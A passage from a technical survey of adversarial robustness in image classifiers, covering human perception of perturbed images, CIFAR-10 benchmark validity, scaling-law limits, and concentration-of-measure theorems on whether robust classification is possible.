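The true label is the sign of x₁, and k controls how often x₂ has the same sign. In the real world k is 100, so x₂ has the right sign only 50.5% of the time and is almost useless. But people who collect datasets leave out odd cases, which strengthens accidental correlations. If k is 1.1 in the dataset, x₂ has the right sign 95.5% of the time. Because x₂ is always 1 or −1, an adversary with an l_∞ radius of 0.99 can't flip its sign, so a classifier that uses only x₂ has a robust accuracy of 95.5% at that radius.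 Yet the true label changes once an adversary moves x₁ by more than 0.5, and this classifier's prediction stays the same.

MNIST has features like x₂. The number of bright pixels in a digit has little to do with whether it is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts the class 8 fairly well, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel barely affect it. All MNIST digits are centred and upright, so even unlimited MNIST data might never include the images the raters disputed. Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits might partly help, because a classifier then can't rely on their position or angle. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but at large training radii they still did worse than an ordinary network.

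### No radius suits every change

For an image x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people see another class. Constant-in-the-ball robustness at a radius above ε*(x) requires a mistake. A radius below ε*(x) avoids this but does not protect the classifier against harmless changes larger than ε*(x), and there are many of these in any l_p norm. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an l_2 change of 19, while random noise of the same size is hard to notice. A classifier that is robust at that radius must label the pineapple a goldfinch, and one that is robust only at a smaller radius may misclassify the noisy image.

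The dilemma would go away under a distance that places every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classifying the images perfectly, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would never be wrong, even with only one labelled example of each class. The l_∞ distance is far from meeting this condition on CIFAR-10, where a nearest-neighbour classifier using it was right about fewer than one test image in five.

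How much this matters depends on the radius. A radius of 0.3 or 0.4 is large for MNIST, where Yang and colleagues treated 0.1 as typical, and none of these studies showed that people change their label at 0.1. For natural images, Tramèr and colleagues cite changes of 16/255 that make a cat look like a shower curtain on ImageNet, and changes of 25/255 that reliably fool people on CIFAR-10. A perfectly robust classifier for CIFAR-10 still exists at 26/255, so here too people's labels change at a radius where the dataset contains no conflict. Both changes are several times larger than the usual benchmark radii.

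### Robust networks as guides to human mistakes

The perturbations that fool an ordinary network look like faint noise to people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that this changes when the network is adversarially trained. Using 224 by 224 pixel photographs from the nine classes of Restricted ImageNet, they attacked an ordinary network and three versions of it adversarially trained at l_2 radii of 1, 3 and 10. They showed the resulting images for 200 milliseconds each to 119 people recruited online, who picked one of the nine classes for each image. Each session also included a few pictures of a plain circle or triangle, which were used to correct for careless answers.

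Perturbations of l_2 size 30 made with the network trained at radius 3 led people to give a class other than the original in about 90% of their answers. Perturbations of the same size made with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. In a second experiment, the perturbations targeted a particular class, such as making a dog look like a crab, and people chose that class 60% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. Blending in a real photograph of the intended class, within the same l_2 limit, did not make people choose that class more often than guessing would. The effect hardly changed with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so brief viewing alone doesn't explain it.

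The contrast between the two kinds of network makes sense given how adversarial training works. An ordinary network relies partly on faint patterns that people don't use, so an attack need only alter those. Adversarial training penalises a network for relying on anything that a small perturbation can erase. An attack on the trained network then has to alter larger, more coherent features, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of fur, many of which people also use. Gaziv and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the internal responses of adversarially trained networks are closer to those of neurons in the primate visual system. They don't claim that people become robust through anything like adversarial training. The perturbations were less effective on people when the network was trained at the smallest radius, and no more effective at radius 10 than at radius 3.

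Attacks on more robust networks are more likely to change what people see, which is awkward for benchmarks.

An l_2 change of size 30 is large by benchmark standards, however. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of such an image, it is about 20 brightness steps per value. The corners of the l_∞ ball of radius 4/255, which researchers use for ImageNet, are only 6.1 from its center in l_2 distance. The study calls 30 small because people's answers are stable under random noise of that size and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. It shows that perturbations much smaller than the typical distance between photographs can change what people see, but it doesn't show that perturbations inside the balls used for testing can. People also needed perturbations about twice as large as the robust network did to make the same share of mistakes. The network guiding the attack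 is an imperfect model of human vision, so a better guide might find smaller perturbations that work on people.

### Invalid images in the CIFAR-10 benchmark

The most direct evidence about benchmark radii comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with about 500 million synthetic images mixed with real ones, and reached 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 93.68% ordinary accuracy. This was the best result on RobustBench in April 2026. Another entry, MeanSparse, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under attacks adapted to it, which is still well above Zhang and Sun's ceiling. The leaderboard lists the network from Mądry and colleagues' original work at 44.04%. On ImageNet, at the smaller radius of 4/255, the best robust accuracy under AutoAttack had reached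 about 60% by 2024.

The network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified the attacked versions of these images, then the originals, and rated their confidence as low or high each time. The language model GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked versions. An attacked image counted as *valid* if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

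In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. A photograph of a horse, for example, now looked fairly convincingly like a dog. The remaining invalid images showed no clear object. Removing the 727 invalid images from the test set raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273).

The three people were right, on average, about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images. If they would also have been right about all of the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be

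(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

The same calculation gives 85.31% for GPT-4, which was right about 44% of the images.

These numbers support the claim that class boundaries run through some of the balls of radius 8/255, but they are much weaker evidence of how many. The raters were three colleagues who knew they were looking at attacked images, which is a small and unusual sample. The images are also only 32 pixels wide, so some are hard to recognise even without an attack. The raters' accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals, which means they also misjudged more than one in ten of the originals. People would therefore lose three or four of the estimated 9.5 percentage points without any attack. The network also misclassifies about 630 test images without an attack, and the 2,629 includes these.

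Other features of the design push the estimate up. AutoAttack searched for images that fool the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that their figures don't represent how people would do under a direct attack. An attack on human vision would find more mistakes. The estimate also assumes that people would be right about all the other 7,371 images, which no one tested. The true figure for people under a worst-case attack at 8/255 is therefore probably below 90.46%, perhaps by a lot.

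The corrected score of 79.49% is also flawed, because one invalid image in a ball doesn't show that the ball contains no valid adversarial example. The horse that AutoAttack turned into a dog may also have a neighbour that people still call a horse but the network calls a frog. The network is then not robust at this image under any definition, and dropping the image from the test set hides the failure. The correction also removes only images on which the network failed. If one of the 7,371 images has a perturbation that changes the class people see, and the network keeps the original label on the perturbed image, the original still counts as a success, although the perturbed image is an invariance-based example. Because the invalid images come from attacking one network, a different network would need its own list, which would make scores hard to compare.

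The raters judged 72% of the attacked images valid. Even if that count is right, label changes explain only about 7 of the 26 points that separate the best network from a perfect score.

Perturbations that change what an image shows may affect training as well. Bartoldson and colleagues show an example in which the attack used in adversarial training, though weaker than AutoAttack, turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog. The network is then trained to classify that image as a horse. The researchers present this as a preliminary observation and did not count such images.

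### Two pictures at a lecture

A smaller demonstration came out of a dispute over another defence, a classifier by Fort and Lakshminarayanan that processes an image at several resolutions, adds noise, and combines predictions from many of the network's layers. They reported that attacks on it often produced recognisable features of the target class. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two successfully attacked images, both within 8/255 of the originals, with a short list of classes to choose from. The audience overwhelmingly called the attacked house a road and consistently called the attacked sea a mountain, as the classifier had. Fort writes that such cases are not infrequent and argues that a benchmark shouldn't count them as failures.

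The evidence for that frequency is weak. It comes from two images chosen in advance, and the audience had to pick from a limited set of answers, which makes agreement more likely than free descriptions would. The note doesn't report how many successful attacks changed people's answers.

The dispute was about how robust the defence is. An early attack had reduced its accuracy to almost zero, but only because of a bug that Fort found. Each round of the attack started from the previous round's result instead of the original image, so perturbations could grow to 160/255. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues published a corrected evaluation in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024). On 100 test images, AutoAttack left the defence with 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, where the best RobustBench entry had 42.66%. But the defence's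 random noise and its rule for combining layers made its gradients almost useless to an attacker. When the researchers attacked a copy that averaged the layers instead, and averaged the gradients over many random draws, robust accuracy fell to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at the perturbations their corrected attack found. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that gave a cat dog-like features, but others were not. They conclude that arguments from human vision can help build intuition about a defence but are not a trustworthy sign of robustness. This counts against the idea that recognisable perturbations show a classifier to be robust, but not against Fort's narrower point that some perturbations within 8/255 change what people see. The cat with dog-like features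 is another example of such a perturbation.

### Whether 90% is a limit

Bartoldson and colleagues arrived at a figure near 90% by a second route. They trained networks with between 6 and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula that predicts the loss on attacked test images. Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and F a score for how far the synthetic images are from real ones, with zero for a perfect match. One of their formulas, with the fitted numbers filled in, is

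loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 × (1 + F)^(−0.28) / D^0.23 + 0.48 × (1 + F)^0.16

They also fitted a straight line that converts the loss into robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = 1.26 − 0.75 × loss

For a network with 366 million parameters, 500 million images and F = 1.65, which roughly matches their best one, the formula gives a loss of 0.69 and an accuracy of about 74%. As N and D grow without limit, only the last term remains. The accuracy limit is then about 90% with perfect synthetic images, where the loss is 0.48, and about 84% with images of the quality they had. Getting close to human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations or, by their estimate, some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

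They conclude that perfect robustness is impossible, and take the match with the human estimate as a sign that label changes are the reason. Both steps are doubtful. Another formula they fitted to the same experiments has a remaining loss of 0.52, which gives a limit of 87%, and the straight line from loss to accuracy has to be extrapolated well past 74%, the highest accuracy any of their networks reached. The human estimate would have been lower if the attack had targeted people. Since both numbers could easily move by several points, their close match isn't strong evidence of a common cause.

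The formula also describes only one family of networks, all trained with TRADES, so it can't show what other classifiers could do. Yang and colleagues trained a network on the CIFAR-10 test images, and it scored almost perfectly on them, so such a score is possible whatever people see in the perturbed versions.

A network can score higher than people on RobustBench because the benchmark compares its answer with the original label. A network is marked correct for answering "horse" even if everyone now calls the perturbed picture a dog. On digits it had never seen, the certified MNIST network matched the original label on 96% of the perturbed images, though people still gave that label to only 63% of them. A CIFAR-10 network that scores well above 90% at 8/255 will probably also be giving original labels to images that people now label differently.

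## Limits that come from high dimension

In 2018, several groups published theorems stating that, in spaces with thousands of dimensions, nearly every input lies close to one that the classifier misclassifies. The theorems hold regardless of how large a network is or how it is trained, and some cover every possible classifier. If real images met the theorems' assumptions, no training method could overcome these limits.

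### Almost all of a sphere lies near its equator

Colouring the northern half of a sphere of radius 1, and every other point within 0.1 of that half measured along the surface, covers 55% of the area in three dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it leaves less than two ten-millionths of the area uncoloured.

On the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, nearly all points lie within a few hundredths of the equator, whichever direction you call north. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so the average square is 1/3,072 and a typical coordinate is about 0.018 in size. A point's height above the equator is one of its coordinates, so a height of 0.1 is more than five standard deviations from the equator.

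The sphere is a standard example of *concentration of measure*, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces nearly all points lie close to any set of moderate size. A classifier can divide the sphere in any way, so a result about hemispheres alone would not be enough. An *isoperimetric inequality* extends it to every shape: among all sets that hold at least half of the sphere's area, the hemisphere grows least when you widen it. Any such set, widened by ε, therefore covers at least this share of a sphere in n dimensions:

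1 − √(π/8) × exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and the whole second term is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷.

### Theorems that cover every classifier

*Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) uses this inequality to prove a limit on robustness. Its proof for data on a sphere has four steps.

1. Choose a class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. With two or more classes there is always one.
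2. The inputs with any other label cover at least half of the sphere. Widened by ε, they cover all but a tiny share of it.
3. A point of class c escapes attack only if it lies in that tiny share, because every other point either has the wrong label or is within ε of an input that does.
4. The data need not be spread evenly. Let V be the highest density of class c anywhere on the sphere, relative to an even spread. The chance that a random point of class c lands in a given region is at most V times the region's share of the area.

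Putting the steps together gives

share of class c that escapes ≤ V × √(π/8) × exp( −(n − 1)ε²/2 )

The proof holds even if the classifier makes no errors on unperturbed data. If class c is spread evenly over a tenth of the sphere, V is 10, and at ε = 0.1 fewer than two points in a million are robust.

But the density factor V can cancel the exponential. Suppose class c fills only the part of the sphere within 84.6 degrees of the north pole. The strip between this region and the equator holds nearly all of the northern hemisphere's area, so the class covers about one ten-millionth of the sphere. V is then about 10⁷, and the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. A classifier that assigns the whole northern hemisphere to class c is robust at every point of the class up to a radius of 0.09.

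The bound also depends on the radius. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image, with every value at 0.5, has an l_2 length of 27.7, so a change of 0.1 on the unit sphere corresponds to an l_2 change of about 2.8 in the image. The usual benchmark radius of 0.5 corresponds to only 0.018 on the sphere, where the exponential is 0.6. At that radius the bound allows 38% of points to escape even if V is 1, and it rules nothing out if V is 10.

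Images with values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere. For the l_2 norm on the cube, the bound becomes

share of class c that escapes ≤ U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class relative to an even spread over the cube. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem has 2π in the exponent, but the proof gives π, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) note in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in this formula, but the cube's diagonal grows with it and is 55 for CIFAR-10. If ten classes each filled a tenth of the cube, a change of l_2 size 1 would defeat at least 93% of the points in any class that gets no more than half of the cube. Under the l_0 distance, it would be enough to change 200 of the 3,072 values to defeat all but one point in 20,000.

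In the l_∞ norm, the theorem is much weaker. The l_2 formula still applies, but at 8/255 its upper bound on the share of a class that is not vulnerable exceeds 1, so it guarantees nothing. A sharper version guarantees that at least 13% of some class is vulnerable when ten classes fill the cube evenly. Shafahi and colleagues show with a simple example that the weakness comes from the l_∞ norm itself rather than the proof. If the cube is cut in two where one pixel value equals 0.5, widening one half by 8/255 in the l_∞ norm adds only 3% of the cube, however many dimensions there are.

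Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, don't assume that images themselves are spread out. They assume instead that a function g, like the networks that generate artificial pictures, turns a list of d normally distributed random numbers into an image. Normal distributions in many dimensions show concentration of measure too. If g is smooth, so that changing the list by a distance t changes the image by at most L × t, then small steps in the list become small steps between images. When no class has more than half of the probability, they prove that

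share of images whose label survives every change of size η ≤ √(π/2) × exp( −(η/L)²/2 )

At most 17% of images keep their predicted class under every change of size up to η = 2L. After rescaling, a typical image has a size of about √d, so if L is 1, a change of 2 is a fifth of the image's size for d = 100 and a fiftieth for d = 10,000. The bound on robustness is tighter with more classes: a change of 0.5L is enough to alter the predicted class of at least 38% of images with two equally common classes and at least 63% with ten.

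Fawzi and colleagues measure stability, counting only changed images that g could have produced. Their theorem therefore applies to human vision as much as to a network. They conclude that if people are robust to small changes, then no smooth function of many random numbers can generate the distribution of natural images. This is a plausible reason why the theorem may not apply to natural images, since a continuous g would make the support connected and the separation between the classes zero in any number of dimensions.

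### Theorems about classifiers that make some mistakes

Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied a problem with two classes that don't touch, one on a sphere and the other on a larger sphere with the same centre. If the radii are 1 and 1.3, a classifier that compares an input's distance from the centre with 1.15 is always right, and it stays right under any l_2 change smaller than 0.15.

The isoperimetric inequality also holds for small sets, and among sets of equal size a round cap grows least. So if a trained network mislabels 1% of the inner sphere in 3,072 dimensions, at least half of that sphere lies within 0.042 of a mistake, and 99% lies within 0.084. Reducing the error to one in 10,000 only increases the distance for half the sphere to 0.067. A network with very low error can therefore have adversarial examples close to almost every point, even though the classes are far apart.

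Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say this result shows that adversarial examples exist even for an optimal classifier. That is false when the spheres are well separated, because the classifier with its threshold at 1.15 has no adversarial examples within a radius of 0.15.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved the same kind of result for any distribution that shows concentration of measure. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, at least half of all inputs lie within a small distance of a mistake, and almost all lie within a somewhat larger distance. For example, if an input consists of 10,000 independent values and distance is the number of values changed, standard inequalities imply that, with an error of 1%, changing at most 304 values is enough to turn 99% of inputs into mistakes. The paper uses exact-in-the-ball robustness,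 under which a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples.

Their assumption concerns the distribution of all classes together. If two classes are equally common, each holds half of the probability, so widening one must cover nearly all of the other. Under this assumption, two equally common classes therefore can't be far apart. Each of the concentric spheres meets the assumption on its own, but the spheres together don't.

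Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, places the condition on each class separately, so his theorem does cover the concentric spheres. Each class must satisfy a *transportation-cost inequality*, a property that implies concentration of measure and that holds for normal distributions and for even distributions on spheres, among others. A classifier with error rate err on a class then becomes vulnerable at most points of that class once the l_2 radius exceeds

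σ × √( 2 ln(1/err) )

where σ is the natural noise level of the class. For a normal distribution, it is the standard deviation in the direction in which the class varies most. The radius is 3.0σ for an error of 1% and 4.3σ for one in 10,000. It becomes infinite as the error goes to zero, so a perfect classifier is under no limit.

Dohmatob also states an l_∞ version in which the radius is smaller by a factor of √n. It doesn't hold for every classifier, though it would be a very strong result for images if it did. Suppose each input in a class has 3,072 independent standard normal values, and the classifier is wrong whenever the first value exceeds 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The stated critical radius is 0.055, but changing every value by that much raises the error only to about 1.2%, because the classifier's errors depend only on the first value.

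| Theorem | Assumption about the data | Classifiers it covers | Notion of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | No class has a very high density anywhere on the sphere or cube | All | Constant-in-the-ball |
| Fawzi and colleagues | A smooth function turns many normal random numbers into images | All | Stability |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | The whole distribution shows concentration of measure | Those with some ordinary error | Exact-in-the-ball |
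| Dohmatob | Each class satisfies a transportation-cost inequality | Those with some ordinary error on the class | Constant-in-the-ball |

### Data that fill almost no volume

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, start from the observation that people are fairly robust on images, so natural images must escape these theorems somehow. They first prove what a robust classifier requires. Inputs lie in a ball of l_2 radius 1, and some classifier has a robust error of at most δ at radius ε. Then for at least one class there is a set that holds at least 1 − δ of the class's probability but has a volume of at most

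C × exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the region that the classifier assigns to the class. The set consists of the points of that region that are more than ε from its edge. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which relates the volumes of sets to the volume of their sum, shows that cutting a margin of ε off any region inside the unit ball leaves at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of its volume. If all classes are equally common, the result holds for every class, with δ multiplied by the number of classes.

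Pal and colleagues call such a distribution *concentrated*, which is confusing because concentration of measure works against robustness, while this property helps it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use the clearer term *localized*. The condition is less strict than it sounds. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the set may fill at most 10^−140 of the region, but shortening a ball's radius by a tenth also leaves only about 10^−140 of its volume. In high dimension, a class can occupy a tiny volume and still extend almost as far as the region around it.

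Small volume alone doesn't make a robust classifier possible, because two classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore define *strongly concentrated* distributions, which need a set S_k for each class k such that:

- S_k holds at least 1 − δ of the probability of class k;
- at most a share γ of class k lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets.

Some classifier then provably has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns class k to everything within ε of S_k, except inputs that are also within ε of another class's set. When δ and γ are both zero, the condition is essentially that classes lie more than 2ε apart, and larger values allow some overlap. In one example, the classes fill two very thin slabs that cross at right angles, so the separation is zero. The classifier fails only near the crossing, and its robust error is at most about 2ε in any number of dimensions.

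Another of their examples is on the unit sphere, where Shafahi and colleagues proved their bound. Class 1 lies within 0.1 of a point P, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 at distance θ from P is proportional to 1/sin^(n−2) θ. The part of the sphere at distance θ has an area proportional to sin^(n−2) θ, which cancels this factor, so the distance of a class 1 point from P is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The density is infinite at P, so the factor V in Shafahi and colleagues' bound is also infinite, and the bound places no limit on robustness in this example.

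The classifier that Pal and colleagues propose puts its boundary at distance 0.1 from P, where the true classes meet. An adversary with radius ε can push any class 1 point within ε of this boundary across it, and these points make up a fraction ε/0.1 of the class. Half of class 1 fails at ε = 0.05 and all of it at ε = 0.1. Almost no class 2 points fail, so the total robust error at those radii is 25% and 50%, which is poor for a classifier meant to show that robust classifiers exist.

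This example allows a better classifier. By concentration of measure, nearly all of class 2 lies close to the equator, about 1.57 from P, and the space between the equator and class 1 is almost empty. In 3,072 dimensions, moving the boundary out to a distance of 0.8 from P mislabels fewer than one class 2 point in 10^400. An adversary with a radius of 0.6 then can't move any class 1 point across the boundary, and can move only about one class 2 point in 10^21 across it. The same geometry that makes classifiers of evenly spread classes vulnerable makes this problem easy, because one class is localized and the other is far from it.

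### Estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10

Whether these theorems limit image classifiers depends on how images are distributed, which nobody knows exactly. In *It Is All About Data*, a review of 77 papers, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) found that most proofs in this area use simple synthetic distributions, such as the uniform distribution or mixtures of normals, that are unlike real datasets.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to measure the limit from the images themselves. Under exact-in-the-ball robustness, the inputs a classifier gets wrong form an error region, and its robust error is the probability that an input lies within ε of that region. The lowest possible robust error for a classifier with an ordinary error of at least α is therefore the minimum, over all regions with probability at least α, of the probability that an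 input lies within ε of the region.

"Empirically Measuring Concentration" restricts the search for error regions because nobody can search all of them. For the l_∞ norm, it covers the densest clusters of training images with up to 75 boxes and treats everything outside the boxes as the error region. It then uses test images to estimate the region's probability before and after widening. The paper proves that this kind of estimate approaches the true answer as the number of boxes and the number of images grow together.

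| Dataset | l_∞ radius | Test images in the error region | Test images within the radius of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 1.23% | 3.64% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 5.72% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% | 28.83% |

So concentration of measure alone doesn't rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier with an ordinary error of 6% and a robust error of 18% at the usual radius. Mahloujifar and colleagues also repeated the search with α set to the ordinary error of the networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best region had a robust error of 8.28%, quite close to the network's 10.70%. On CIFAR-10, the best region had a robust error of 29.21% and the network 52.96%. Mahloujifar and colleagues concluded that concentration of measure can't be the only reason why networks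 are vulnerable.

Later progress supports them. The network by Bartoldson and colleagues has an ordinary error of 6.32% on CIFAR-10 and a robust error of 26.29%. That robust error is about half that of the 2017 network, but still about eight points above the 18.13% in the table.

A better search could find a region that grows less, so the 18.13% isn't a lower bound. The estimate also depends only on how the images cluster, not on their labels. It would be the same if the classes overlapped completely, so it can't show that a classifier with that error region and the right label everywhere else could be learned.

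For the l_2 norm, one group built error regions from balls around training images. On CIFAR-10, expanding the best region by a radius of 0.49, almost the benchmark value, raised its share of images only from 5.14% to 5.83%. Gilmer and colleagues had earlier found a region on MNIST that held 1% of the images and lay at an average l_2 distance of 6.59 from the rest. A typical digit is about that far from the nearest digit of another class, so errors don't have to lie closer to it than the other classes do.

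### Whether larger images are easier to attack

The estimates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are for small images. Networks for large photographs are usually easier to fool than networks for MNIST, and some researchers have attributed this to the larger number of input dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this idea with "big MNIST", in which each pixel of a digit becomes a block of b × b identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by b² and every l_2 distance between digits by b. They prove that the best possible l_2 robustness also grows by a factor of b. If every classifier of the original digits fails on some share of them at radius ε, every classifier of the enlarged digits fails on at least the same share at radius bε, and the reverse also holds. One direction of the proof uses a classifier that averages each block back into a single pixel. Averaging shrinks any perturbation's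 l_2 norm by a factor of at least b, so a classifier that is robust at radius ε on the original digits gives one that is at least as robust at radius bε on the enlarged digits.

The density factor U grows as the images get larger, which exactly offsets the effect of the extra dimensions. In experiments, ordinary networks became less robust as the digits grew. With adversarial training, the radius a network could withstand doubled each time the width of the digits doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions). They found the CIFAR-10 networks far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training, and attribute this to the photographs being more complex and spread over more of the space.

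Copying pixels adds no detail, but real high-resolution photographs contain more information than small ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore shrank large images instead, to widths of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels. They used photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and artificial images that the classifier had to trace to one of ten image generators (ResynthDB).

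They first checked whether the classes are localized. For each class they measured the volume of the smallest box that contains all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary. In n dimensions the volume equals exp(−λn), so the geometric mean of the box's sides is exp(−λ), compared with 1 for the cube. For VegSeed, λ rose from 0.80 at a width of 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96, so the mean side fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The other two datasets showed the same trend. Under Shafahi and colleagues' bound, dimension can force adversarial examples only if π times the mean squared change per value is larger than λ. The changes that fool these networks have mean squares below 10⁻³, which is hundreds of times too small even for the most robust network, so the bound does not rule out robustness to changes of this size.

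The volumes are rough estimates because a box that size in 27,648 dimensions needs more images than any class had. The researchers therefore created up to 100 altered copies of each picture by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing it. Copies of a few hundred pictures vary less than new pictures would, which makes the boxes too small, but λ would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds for the bound to become relevant again. The boxes around whole datasets were also small, so most of the localization reflects what all images have in common, such as neighbouring pixels with similar values, rather than a gap between the classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it intractable to check in general whether real image classes are also far enough apart to be strongly concentrated.

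They then trained 192 networks, combining four architectures, four kinds of training or defence, four image widths and the three datasets. For each network, they searched for the smallest change that fooled it on each image it classified correctly, and recorded the mean squared change that was enough to fool it on 90% of those images. The next table gives this figure for the most robust network at the smallest and largest image widths. The l_2 sizes are calculated from it, since the squared l_2 size is the mean squared change times the number of values in the image.

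| Dataset | Mean squared change, 64 pixels | Mean squared change, 400 pixels | l_2 size, 64 pixels | l_2 size, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 7.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The mean squared change fell by a factor of 6 to 23, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples get easier to make as the dimension grows. But the total l_2 change rose, so the conclusion depends on the measure. The mean square is fairer for comparing images of different sizes because it better reflects how visible a change is. If images were spread evenly over the cube, the l_2 size of the change would stay the same and the mean square would fall 39-fold, in proportion to the increase in the number of values. If larger images behaved like big MNIST, the mean square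 would not fall. The networks' results were between these two cases.

The data can't force this decline on every classifier. As with big MNIST, a classifier for 400-pixel images could first shrink each image to 64 pixels by averaging and then apply the best 64-pixel network. Averaging never raises the mean squared size of a perturbation, so the combined classifier would be about as robust and as accurate as the small network. It would typically be less accurate on unperturbed images than networks that work on the full image. But it would keep robustness that those networks lose, which suggests that the decline comes from the networks and their training. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

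They also studied targeted attacks, which aim for a particular wrong label. They prove that if each class gets at least a share V₀ of the cube and no class has a very high density, reaching a chosen class takes an extra l_2 distance of only about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), whatever the dimension. For V₀ = 0.1 this is 0.86. Like Shafahi and colleagues' bound, the proof assumes evenly spread data, an assumption their own measurements contradict. In their experiments, targeted attacks still needed larger changes than untargeted ones, but the difference in mean squared change shrank as the images got larger.

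## How the shape of class boundaries creates adversarial examples

An image can lie close to a class boundary, where the true label changes, or to a decision boundary, where a classifier's output changes. Class boundaries are a property of the data and limit every classifier. A decision boundary depends on the particular classifier and can pass close to images that are far from any class boundary, which is how most of the adversarial examples that researchers find arise. For example, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has zero robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, although the closest images with different labels are 54/255 apart.

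### Data near the class boundary

In one example, inputs are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1. Inputs inside a central disc of radius 0.3 belong to class A and the rest to class B, so A makes up 28.3% of the data. If an adversary can move an input by up to 0.05 in l_2 distance, the true classifier is not robust at any input within 0.05 of the disc's edge. These inputs form a ring between radius 0.25 and 0.35 that holds 18.8% of the data.

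If the boundary is smooth and ε is small, the share of data at risk is roughly

2ε × length of the boundary × average density of the data along it

In more than two dimensions, the boundary's area replaces its length. A long or winding boundary does not reduce robustness where there are no data. If the ring contained no data, the true classifier would be perfectly robust whatever the shape of the disc.

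Because the boundary is curved, the outer half of the ring contains 10.2% of the data and the inner half only 8.6%. A classifier can take advantage of this by placing its boundary at radius 0.25. It is then robust at every B but not at the As between radius 0.20 and radius 0.30, which are 15.7% of the data. No classifier can do better, because you can pair each of these As with a different B at most 0.1 away, and no classifier is robust at both points of a pair. The classifier with radius 0.25 misclassifies 8.6% of the data even without perturbations.

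Robust error is higher when a class occupies thin regions. If nine discs of radius 0.1, arranged in a 3 × 3 grid, replace the single disc, class A still makes up 28.3% of the data, but its boundary is three times as long, and the true classifier's robust error rises to 56.5%. The best robust classifier now predicts B everywhere and has a robust error of 28.3%. In general, it predicts B throughout any disc whose radius is 2ε or less.

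### How far the best robust classifier moves

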